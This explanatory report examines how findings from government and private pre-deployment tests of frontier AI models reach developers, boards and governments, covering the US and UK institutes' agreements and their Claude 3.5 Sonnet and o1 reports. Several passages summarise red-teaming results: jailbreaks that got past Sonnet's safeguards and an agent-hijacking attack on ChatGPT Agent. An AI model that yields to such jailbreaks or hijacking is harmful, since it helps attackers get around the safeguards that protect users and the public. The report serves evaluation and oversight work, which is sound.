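# Reporting terms when government institutes and outside evaluators test frontier AI models

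## Who tests frontier models and what reporting terms settle

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, called developers, train and release them. Since 2023, several developers have let outside bodies test their models, often before public release. These testers include government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom, and private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. Their findings are useful to engineers who could fix a fault, executives who decide on release, company directors, security agencies, allied governments and customers. Reporting terms are the rules on which of these people receive the results, when, and under what confidentiality, and on who may share or publish them.

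### Frontier models and pre-deployment tests

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, calls the term "frontier" contested and uses it to mean the cutting edge of AI advancement. It defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a system's safety-relevant properties. Those properties include how much a model would help someone planning a cyberattack or a chemical weapon, how well its safeguards hold up, and whether it can deceive the people operating it. A pre-deployment test is an evaluation that an outside body carries out before the developer releases the model.

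*Our First Year*, which Ilott and Leung wrote as the British institute's director and chief technology officer, describes several of the institute's testing methods. Automated sets of hundreds of questions give a quick reading of a model's abilities. For a closer look, specialists in a given threat probe the model by hand, a practice known as red-teaming. The institute also ran trials in which novices or computer science students attempted a potentially harmful task with AI, to measure how much the AI improved their chances of success.

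Developers run tests like these themselves, so why bring in anyone else? One reason is that outsiders otherwise have to take the developer's word. In 2023 the UK government observed that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, to no common standard, and that nobody outside could verify them. Another is knowledge. Some national security tests depend on very sensitive information that only governments hold, and a company chemist cannot judge whether a model's answer fills a gap in a weapons recipe if the missing step is a state secret. OpenAI, for its part, gives protection against blind spots as a reason for inviting external testers. There is some evidence that outsiders do find things. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from mid-2026, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with its Mythos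 and Fable models list multiple vulnerabilities that the British institute found. (Such a document, in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, risks and safety tests, is a system card.)

The AI Security Institute, as the British body is now called, considers the science too young for outside tests to certify that a system is safe, even when they find no problems. The timing of tests is also in dispute. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, said that external deployment is no longer the important barrier for harm. Some evaluators want tests during training rather than just before release. If they are right, a finding that reaches the developer a week before release may already be late, because the company's own staff and systems can use a model long before customers do.

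### The testers

The US institute began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for most of the time since. It was created as a result of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. Its public funding is small. Transformer put its 2026 funds at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from a government technology loan. The institute works through voluntary agreements and is not a regulator, and neither the federal government nor AI companies are legally required to heed its findings. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"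 by foreign governments.

The UK government lists the AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025 (UK AISI under both names), as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which received an initial £100 million from the government. Ministers promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding each year to the end of the decade if the need persisted. According to Transformer, UK AISI has almost six times as much funding as CAISI and more than three times as many staff. According to its founding paper, the institute is not a regulator and is not responsible for release decisions. At the end of its first year, in which it evaluated 16 models, Ilott and Leung wrote that ministers planned to put it on a statutory footing, but in mid-2026 it still lacked direct regulatory powers. A developer that dislikes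 a finding from either institute can therefore release the model anyway, unless another authority intervenes.

Private evaluators have no public authority. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, left OpenAI in 2022 because, TIME reported, she felt that a neutral third party should be developing AI evaluations. METR is funded by donations and has a policy on conflicts of interest. It discloses that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and tokens (the units in which developers meter use). TIME described Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn co-founded, as an AI safety nonprofit in the months after OpenAI's o1 model appeared. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with such evaluators while questions about the field's independence persisted. Those questions persist because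 even a donor-funded evaluator needs the developer's permission to access an unreleased model, and the developer can attach conditions to that access.

Public and private testing sometimes overlap. The company Scale AI has a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with the US institute. A CRADA lets a federal laboratory and an outside party do research together. Under this one, the government chose the subject of a test and Scale built it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the test, DualChem, was the agreement's first product and that Scale used its 600 chemistry questions to test roughly 30 frontier models.

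### Events from 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 the UK government hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and turned its taskforce into the UK AISI. The institute's founding paper, an early statement of where test results should go, said it would "appropriately share its findings" with policymakers, regulators, private companies, international partners and the public. It would also give evaluation outcomes to other countries where developers planned to deploy a model, if it could do so safely. How much the institute would share depends largely on the word "appropriately", which the paper does not define.

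The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together. On 29 August 2024, the US AISI announced memoranda of understanding (written statements of intended cooperation, usually not legally binding) with Anthropic and OpenAI. The memoranda provided for access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

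Both institutes changed their names in 2025. On 14 February Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the UK institute's name and said that its work would not change. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* explained that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not address bias or freedom of speech. The US AISI became CAISI on 3 June. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of regulation "under the guise of national security", but he kept the body within NIST and its agreements voluntary.

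On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. On 30 June, a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) addressed reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. In August, the White House finalised separate, voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities. The official who announced them did not immediately give details of how the government would report the results, according to Rozen (2026) in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

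By late October 2026, the US institute had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The likely cause is an executive order of 29 September, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Most documents about the institute's testing still use the name CAISI.

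### Five questions about a test result

Reporting terms answer five questions.

1. Who receives the results? The first recipient may be a safety team at the developer, a government department, or both.
2. When do they receive them? A finding that arrives before release can still change the release.
3. What is confidential? The developer may want to protect proprietary information, meaning its confidential scientific, business or financial information. A government may want to protect dangerous technical detail, and a tester its own questions, since developers can train a model on any test that circulates widely.
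4. Who may pass the results on? This is onward sharing, for example from an institute to another agency or to an allied government.
5. Who may publish them, and does anyone else have to approve the text first?

Suppose an outside tester asks an unreleased model to break into a copy of a records server that many hospitals use. The model succeeds in 3 of 20 attempts, each time through a flaw that nobody has reported. Release is ten days away. Here are three invented sets of terms that the tester might be working under.

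| | Developer only | Government sharing | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the finding | The developer's safety team | The safety team and a government institute | The developer's safety team |
| When | Before release | Before release | Before release |
| What is confidential | Everything | Everything, outside government | Technical details of the flaw |
| Who may pass it on | Nobody | The institute, to the national cyber agency | Nobody until publication |
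| Who may publish | The developer | The developer | The tester, after the developer checks for proprietary information |

Under the first set of terms, the developer can strengthen the model's safeguards, but the firm that makes the server isn't told, and the hospitals stay exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. Under the second, the cyber agency is told and can press for a repair, but the public may never learn that an AI model found the flaw. Under the third, rival developers and outside researchers eventually read about the model's abilities, and the server's maker finds out when they do, perhaps weeks after release. If the finding instead arrived the day after release, each set's recipients would stay the same, but the developer would be deciding whether to withdraw the model rather than whether to release it.

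### Results, reports and summaries

The word "results" can mean at least three things. One is the raw logs, which for the hospital test record every command the model typed in twenty attempts, three of them successful. The tester's engineers need these logs to check the work, and the developer's engineers need them to reproduce it. The logs also contain working instructions for an attack, which is a good reason to let only a few people read them.

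In the written report, the evaluator interprets the logs. Three successes in twenty attempts is a rate of 15 per cent, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 38 per cent. The evaluator might add that an attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 15 per cent chance of success, ten attempts give about an 80 per cent chance of at least one break-in. A careful evaluator would also record that they had, say, five days with an early version of the model, and that the finished version might do better.

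Someone at the developer then condenses the report into an even shorter summary for management, which may reduce the hospital test to "external testers found limited cyber capability, and mitigations are in place". That sentence could be entirely true, but it omits the numbers, the five days and the unrepaired server. The passage on outside testing in a system card can be a similar summary, written for the public.

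Each version can go to different readers, so terms that allow "results" to be shared without specifying the version don't settle which one each reader gets. An agency that receives only the summary has to trust whoever wrote it, because it can't run the attack again and form its own view as it could with the logs.

That difference matters most for a company's board, the group of directors who oversee the company on behalf of its owners or, in some cases, a stated mission. Directors typically appoint the chief executive and can dismiss them. They also approve the largest decisions and are responsible for making sure that somebody is managing the serious risks. Management, meaning the chief executive and the other executives, runs the company from day to day and would ordinarily deal with outside testers and decide when a model is ready. Most directors have other jobs and meet a few times a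 year, and sometimes a smaller risk or safety committee looks at particular subjects more closely. They work largely from papers that management prepares. Unless an agreement, a law or the board's own rules require a fuller account, a director will probably see the hospital finding as one line in those papers, if at all, and would have to know that a longer report exists to ask for it.

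## The agreements between developers and the US and UK institutes

No testing agreement between a developer and the US institute appears to be public in full. Outsiders know about these agreements from press releases, a spokesperson's remark and short statements by company executives. The British government has published three memoranda with developers. They state their legal force clearly, but they cover schools, data centres and public services and contain little about testing. Nothing public in either country requires anyone to report findings to a company's board.

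### The US memoranda of August 2024

NIST described the US AISI's separate memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI as frameworks for the institute to access major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies would also collaborate on research into how to evaluate models' capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with UK AISI to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

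Only the planned feedback concerns who receives the findings. The developer would receive it, and British staff would presumably have to see some of the results to help write it. But NIST said the institute "plans" to provide it, so the memoranda may not require it. NIST also did not specify whether the feedback would be a written report or a phone call, who at the company would get it, or whether it would arrive before the model's release.

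The promise of access is also loose. A framework for receiving models is weaker than a commitment to hand over each one, and the announcement does not define a "major" model or give a number of days. The companies also described the timing differently. According to SC Media, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed "pre-release testing of our future models". In FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark spoke of tests "before widespread deployment", which could include testing a model that some customers were already using.

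Sixteen companies, including these two, had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. FedScoop judged that the memoranda went further than those commitments because they let the government examine the models.

Governments had begun sharing results before either company signed. In June 2024, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with the US institute, with which Anthropic then had no memorandum. The two institutes were relying on their own agreement from that April. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* promised "information-sharing" and staff exchanges under that agreement. Anthropic itself announced that the results had been shared, so it evidently did not object, but the case shows that a developer's results can reach a government with which it has no agreement.

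### The 2026 agreements and the renegotiation

NIST gave more detail in May 2026, when CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST, the agreements support information-sharing that leads to "voluntary product improvements" and gives the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition in AI. The government therefore wants the results for its own use, even if the developer has nothing to fix.

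Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. A finished model will usually refuse to help design a chemical weapon, and a tester who gets only refusals learns little about what the model knows. Without the safeguards, the tester can measure the model's underlying ability, which matters because a determined user may find a way around them. Such a version is also more dangerous if it leaks, so both sides have more reason to keep the details of the test secret.

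The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where government specialists can draw on secret information, and experts from other agencies may take part. But the findings may also be classified, and an engineer or director without a security clearance could not then read them in full. NIST did not explain what a developer receives after a classified test.

By the time of the announcement, CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the commerce secretary's directions and President Trump's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that these partnerships are "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". That remark is the best public evidence that the two older agreements are still memoranda of understanding. The three newer ones probably are too, but NIST calls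 them only "agreements".

Nobody has published the date of the renegotiation or the clauses that changed. The announcements differ in that NIST promised feedback together with the British institute in 2024 but did not mention Britain in 2026. The parties may have dropped the joint feedback, or the press office may have left it out. The institutes' partnership survived in a broader agreement between the two governments, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom. Its passage on the institutes covers measurement, standards, a better understanding of the most advanced models and staff exchanges, but does not mention sharing test results.

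The American side of these agreements has been unstable. Chris Fall, the director who announced the May agreements, resigned after a few months. By November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Without the texts of the agreements, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that agreed to share results with an institute in the Commerce Department also agreed to share them with the White House.

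### A second American channel

In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework that gave developers another way to submit a model. President Trump had told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to design it two months earlier, in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, a developer would be able to give the government access to a model with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order calls for confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. NIST has only a consulting role.

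Officials are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The law firm Wilson Sonsini warned that developers may therefore learn little about how the government evaluates their models. The order sets no deadline for a reply, and developers have few ways to challenge an NSA decision to designate their model as one of concern.

Assessments under the order may build on CAISI's existing evaluations, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). If so, results that a developer gave the institute under one set of terms could inform an NSA decision under another. Outsiders cannot compare the terms, because the White House has no plans to publish the framework. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the details.

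### Freedom of information requests

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, so it is an obvious way to seek the texts of the agreements. The journalist Todd Feathers used it in April 2024 to request records of a NIST consortium on AI safety, and NIST sent an interim response with documents. But that request, *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas* (Feathers 2024), was about the meetings of a separate body and came four months before the first memoranda.

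No copy of the 2024 memoranda, their renegotiated versions or the May 2026 agreements has come to light, through that Act or otherwise. NIST has not necessarily refused to release them, since a request may be pending or nobody may have made one. NIST publishes a template for its cooperative research agreements, but it is unknown whether the memoranda use any of its terms.

### How UK AISI gets access

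British testing is based on a political promise. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, 11 countries and leading developers agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The developers included Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, called it a landmark agreement to test new models before release. No text setting out each company's obligations appears to be public.

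The companies soon described the promise in different ways. In spring 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told POLITICO that developers could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute. Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". In May the British institute gave a more positive account, reporting "real engagement" from the leading companies and saying it had already tested one frontier model before deployment.

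The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the institute is part of, later signed memoranda with three developers. The first is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), which Peter Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei signed on 13 February 2025. On testing, it commits the UK and Anthropic only to "continue their research collaboration" through the institute, to understand the capabilities and security risks of AI systems and reduce those risks. It has no clause on sharing test results.

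OpenAI's agreement followed in July. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the section on technical information exchange raises the possibility of "a new technical information sharing programme" with the institute. It also says the parties might work to deepen knowledge "across government" of what models can do, which suggests that information could be shared beyond the institute. But the section introduces these ideas with "may include", so neither side has promised any of them.

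DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published that December, is the only one of the three memoranda that mentions access to models. Under it, Google DeepMind will give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models" and promises "enhanced technical information exchange" on capabilities, economic effects and emerging security risks. The memorandum does not define "priority" or tie access to a release date. It lasts 36 months and includes rules on personal data but none on the confidentiality of test results.

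All three agreements are voluntary and "not legally binding", and all three are "without prejudice" to binding agreements. The second phrase leaves room for separate contracts, such as a nondisclosure agreement. The working rules for British tests are probably in contracts of that kind, though none are public. It would be surprising if a company handed over an unreleased model worth billions under only a non-binding agreement.

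Another memorandum is public only through an announcement, the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. The announcement describes a research agreement that provides for shared data and joint publications. The first subjects are AI's effects on the economy and monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. The agreement builds on the partners' earlier model testing, but the promise of joint publications concerns research and may not cover the results of a pre-deployment test.

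### What happens when a party breaks the terms

US and UK courts ask whether the parties meant to be bound, so a document titled "memorandum of understanding" can still be a contract. The British memoranda expressly rule this out, but outsiders cannot check whether the American agreements do. Lawyers and officials call the American agreements voluntary, which means that a company chooses whether to enter them. An agreement entered voluntarily can still be binding, as an office lease is.

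If a party breaks a non-binding memorandum, the other party has no claim in court. It can protest, tell the public or stop cooperating.

A CRADA, such as Scale AI's with the US institute, creates real obligations. A federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not money, and the two sides agree in writing who owns the data and inventions. A partner can take legal action if the other side leaks its confidential data. The duty to keep collaborating is weaker, because either side can ordinarily leave by giving notice.

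If a supplier fails to deliver under a commercial contract, the customer can withhold payment, claim its losses or sometimes obtain a court order. The British government's memorandum with Anthropic expressed a wish to improve online public services, and DSIT later selected Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. If Anthropic had declined that work, the department could not have sued on the memorandum, whereas it could sue a supplier that abandoned a signed contract halfway through.

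#### A developer withholds a model

If Google DeepMind released a new model without first showing it to UK AISI, DSIT could complain, citing the words "priority technical access", but it could not force the company to provide the model or pay damages. The institute could still test the public version as any customer can, but only with the safeguards on and too late to influence the release.

If a CRADA named the model and a delivery date, a developer that missed the date would be in breach. But the government's practical remedy would probably be to end the project, which would hardly deter a company that wants to avoid the test. Even a commercial contract would help only if its drafters had planned for this case, because damages normally compensate for a loss, and the loss from a missed safety test is hard to value. A fixed payment for each day of delay or a clause forbidding release until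 the test was complete would work better, but no public agreement contains either.

A similar case may have occurred in 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed a Telegraph report, the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models before release, but reversed the request by October. It is unclear whether any developer complied. A developer that did would not have broken any legal duty under the published British memoranda. British access therefore depended partly on the goodwill of the US government, which had not signed any of those memoranda.

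#### A developer ignores a finding

If the developer in the earlier hospital example read the finding and released the model unchanged, it would not breach a memorandum, a CRADA or a commercial contract unless the parties had also agreed that the developer must act on findings. Agreeing to give evaluators access does not commit a developer to act on what they find, and nothing in the public documents requires it to.

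In practice, developers often act on the institutes' findings. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Its testers combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack succeeded in about half of their attempts. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which also led to fixes. These cases are good evidence that voluntary terms work for faults that a company can fix quickly and would be embarrassed to leave, but much weaker evidence that they work when the only remedy is to delay a profitable release.

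In June 2026, the US government used a request and a directive, rather than the testing agreements, to seek limits on model releases. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners, the first such request before a launch. Anthropic received a directive three days after it launched Fable 5. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that the government cited national security and disagreed with the company about a perceived flaw in the model's safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for all customers and regained permission only after weeks of negotiations, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, although a White House official still described companies' participation as "voluntary". A developer with no contractual duty to act on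 a finding may therefore still face a government order about the same flaw.

Non-binding promises can still have legal consequences. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, urges companies to check that their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A developer that told an attorney general that the institute tests all its models, and then skipped one, could get into legal trouble over that statement even if nobody could enforce the memorandum.

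### The agreements compared

"Not public" means that a rule may exist where outsiders cannot see it. "None" means that the published text has no such rule.

| Agreement | Date | Legal form | Text public? | Named recipient of results | Publication rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley testing agreement | November 2023 | Voluntary political commitment | No detailed text found | Not public | Not public |
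| US AISI with Anthropic and with OpenAI | 29 August 2024 | Two memoranda; legal force not public | No | The developer, through planned feedback | Not public |
| The same two, renegotiated | By 5 May 2026 | "Updated MOUs"; legal force not public | No | Not public | Not public |
| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | 5 May 2026 | "Agreements"; exact form not public | No | Not public | Not public |
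| White House testing framework | August 2026 | Voluntary framework | No | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" under the executive order | Not public |
| DSIT with Anthropic | 13 February 2025 | Memorandum, not legally binding | Yes | None | None |
| DSIT with OpenAI | Published 21 July 2025 | Memorandum, not legally binding | Yes | None | None |
| DSIT with Google DeepMind | Published 11 December 2025 | Memorandum, not legally binding | Yes | None | None |
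| UK AISI with Google DeepMind, on research | December 2025 | Memorandum; legal force not public | No | Not public | Joint publications planned; rule not public |
| UK AISI's working terms for each test | Not public | Not public | No | Not public | Not public |

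## How findings reached Anthropic and OpenAI before release

The US agreements are not public, but the American and British institutes published long technical reports on two joint tests from late 2024, first of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then of OpenAI's o1. They gave each company their initial findings before it released the model. The institutes named only the company as the recipient, so outsiders cannot tell whether the findings reached an engineer, the chief executive or the board. In 2025 the institutes began testing both companies' safeguards repeatedly, and the companies' accounts of that work do mention technical teams.

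### From first access to public report

Each test began when the developer gave the institutes access to the unreleased model for a limited period. The institutes ran separate tests but worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. For Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI describe four stages. Staff first tried their tests on a "development set" of practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for technical faults that held the model back. They then adjusted their instructions and software to remove those faults, using the separate practice tasks because tuning the software on the real ones could inflate the scores. Next they ran the full set of tests, and finally they reviewed the results, corrected a few remaining bugs and prepared a report.

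The early version of o1 that OpenAI supplied for testing had trouble using software tools and formatting its output. According to US AISI and UK AISI (2024), some problems remained after the full run, so staff went back to the practice tasks, made more repairs and ran everything again.

The institutes then shared their initial findings with the developer before it released the model. NIST had planned joint feedback of this kind when it announced the memoranda that August. Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their report 28 days later, on 19 November, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the report followed 13 days later, on 18 December, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

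Anthropic had findings at least 28 days before the public did, and OpenAI at least 13. The institutes did not publish when access began, how many days they spent testing, or when the findings reached each company. Either company could therefore have received them two weeks before release or the night before, and it would have had much chance to change the model only if it had the two weeks.

### The main results

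The institutes compared each new model with several that the public could already use. These are the main scores from the two technical reports, each beside the best score among the comparison models. The models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
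| UK: hacking challenges at "technical non-expert" level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: hacking challenges at "cybersecurity apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models (100% is the best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

US AISI's 40 challenges come from Cybench, a public collection that researchers at Stanford University drew from four professional hacking competitions. In each one, the contestant exploits a weakness in a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. US AISI gave every model ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and counted it as solved if any attempt found the flag. The best of ten is a reasonable measure because a user who can easily check whether an attempt worked can keep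 trying.

On that measure, o1 solved 18 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. US AISI and UK AISI found that o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that no other model solved. No model solved any challenge that took the first human team more than 75 minutes.

UK AISI used 47 challenges. It took 15 from a public competition. Its own experts and outside experts developed the other 32 privately, so they were less likely to be in a model's training data. Expert reviewers rated each challenge's difficulty. An "apprentice" challenge requires the skills of someone with one to three years' professional experience in cybersecurity.

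UK AISI also tested how much a human helper could improve Sonnet's performance. One tester gave the model hints on a difficult challenge with three flaws to exploit. US AISI and UK AISI report that Sonnet consistently found two of the flaws but could not complete the core of the task, even with the hints.

US AISI tested biology with five sets of multiple-choice questions about practical research, totaling 1,166 questions. Sonnet did worse than human experts at planning DNA cloning, troubleshooting laboratory procedures and reading figures, but matched them at reading tables. With software tools, it slightly exceeded them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. o1 also matched the experts on tables, and with tools it came close to them on sequences. UK AISI also tested biology but did not publish its findings.

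The most worrying results concerned Sonnet's safeguards. The institutes tested these with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. US AISI had an automated grader score the answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Without a jailbreak, 98 per cent of answers scored 1. With each of four jailbreaks, at least half scored 4 or 5.

UK AISI tested the new version of Sonnet with a jailbreak it had developed against the previous version. On one set of harmful requests, the new version complied with 78 per cent on the first attempt and 98 per cent at least once in five attempts. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting harmful answers, and added that other public models had similar weaknesses. Anthropic may have learned before release that an old attack still worked, but the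 institutes did not say what their initial findings contained or how the company responded.

### Who held the 45 per cent figure

o1's score on the 40 challenges was probably the most striking number in its report. The table follows that number from the first logs to publication.

| Step | Who is documented as having it | What is not documented |
|---|---|---|
| US AISI runs 400 attempts, ten at each challenge | US AISI had the logs, and experts from two other US agencies read transcripts | Whether OpenAI kept its own record of the attempts |
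| US AISI calculates the score | US AISI | When UK AISI saw it |
| The institutes share initial findings with OpenAI | OpenAI had "initial findings", with no list of their contents | Whether they included the 45 per cent, and who read them |
| OpenAI releases o1 on 5 December | Nobody | Whether the people who approved the release knew the score |
| The institutes publish on 18 December | Anyone who opens the report | Whether any OpenAI director read it |

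It is unclear from the published wording whether OpenAI knew the 45 per cent figure before release. Staff ran the full set of tests twice and repaired their software in between. If they briefed OpenAI after the first run, the score at that point may have been different, and probably lower. The institutes also do not say whether they shared the findings in a draft report, in slides or in conversation.

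At OpenAI, the findings most likely went to the staff who tested models themselves. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* asks for regular technical discussions, before and during a test, with the company's teams that know most about evaluating the model. Those staff or their managers would then have decided whether an executive or a director needed to hear about the 18 solved challenges.

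OpenAI may also have had a similar number already, since Cybench is public and the company could have run the same challenges at any time. It may also have been able to see the institute's attempts, because developers can often log how people use their models. UK AISI says evaluators need to protect their tests from this, for example with a guarantee that the developer will not log them. Neither report mentions such a guarantee.

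### What a decision-maker could conclude

Both reports carry a disclaimer that readers should not take the results as an indication of whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release". The institutes call their findings preliminary and partial, and say that judging the size and likelihood of a risk requires information they did not collect. The o1 findings were also limited because US AISI and UK AISI tested a version without the full set of mitigations planned for the public release.

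If an OpenAI executive had the o1 results just before the launch, they could properly conclude that the model was able to solve at least 18 of the 40 challenges. Its true ability may have been higher, because the testers spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and they expected users to find ways to get better performance from the model. UK AISI wrote that it had too little time to estimate the upper limit of o1's hacking ability.

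o1 also appeared broadly similar to models already on the market, except in cryptography challenges. This matters for a release decision because a new model that can do no more than existing ones gives criminals little extra help. But the institutes warn against relying on the comparisons, partly because their software may have suited some models better than others.

The scores are also less stable than they look. The upgraded Sonnet appears in both reports, first as the model under test and then as a comparison for o1. Its score on the British apprentice-level challenges rose from 36 per cent in the first report to 46 per cent in the second, while its score on the American machine-learning tasks fell from 57 to 49 per cent. The institutes had changed some of the tasks and limits in between, and the remaining differences are probably due to chance. A ten-point lead over another model is therefore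 weak evidence that a model is more capable.

The American result for o1 is somewhat more reliable than that, because all the models faced the same 40 challenges and o1 solved every one that any other model solved. Even so, it solved only four more than the best comparison model. US AISI put the standard error of o1's score at 8 percentage points, so a different set of 40 similar challenges could plausibly have produced a score anywhere from about 29 to 61 per cent.

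The executive could not conclude whether the finished o1 was safe or dangerous. The joint test did not cover o1's safeguards. The early version's missing mitigations may have made it more willing than the public version to attempt hacking tasks, while its trouble with tools may have made it worse at them. The report does not contain enough information to determine which effect was larger.

Anthropic's position was different because the institutes had tested Sonnet's safeguards and got past them. An Anthropic executive who saw those results could reasonably conclude that the company should not rely on the model's refusals alone. Whether to release the model would then depend on how much harm it could do once someone had bypassed its refusals, and on Anthropic's other defences, which the institutes did not test. The biology questions don't establish how much harm it could do, since they covered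 ordinary research skills and left out knowledge of biological weapons.

The disclaimers are reasonable because UK AISI already considered the science too young to certify a model as safe, and a developer could advertise a favourable report as government approval. But the institutes leave the hardest judgement to a company that wants to sell the model. UK AISI hoped eventually to define in advance which results would count as crossing a dangerous threshold. The o1 report has no such threshold, so nobody was obliged to act on a score of 45 per cent.

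The summary of the o1 report could also have misled a decision-maker who read nothing else. It gives the model's score on the apprentice-level challenges as 46 per cent, equal to the best comparison model, but the detailed results and the institutes' web overview both give 36 per cent. The Sonnet report also contains errors, including a passage that dates the model's release to 10 October. These errors are small, but they remained in the published versions, and the findings that the companies received earlier had presumably been checked less.

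### Testing against a deadline

Testers often have to finish shortly before a model is released. UK AISI says it dealt with this by testing in three tiers and starting a slower tier only if it found something concerning in a faster one.

| Tier | What testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Run automated tests across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
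| Standard | Add manual work, new attacks on the safeguards and some expert probing | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Add full expert probing and possibly trials with human participants | Several weeks |

If a developer gives the institute three weeks before release, the light tier could take two of them. If that tier produced an alarming result, the standard tier could take another two weeks, and the model would be public before the testers finished. The elevated tier would take several more weeks. More worrying early results take longer to confirm, so a developer with a fixed release date may have to rely on the least reliable evidence when the decision matters most.

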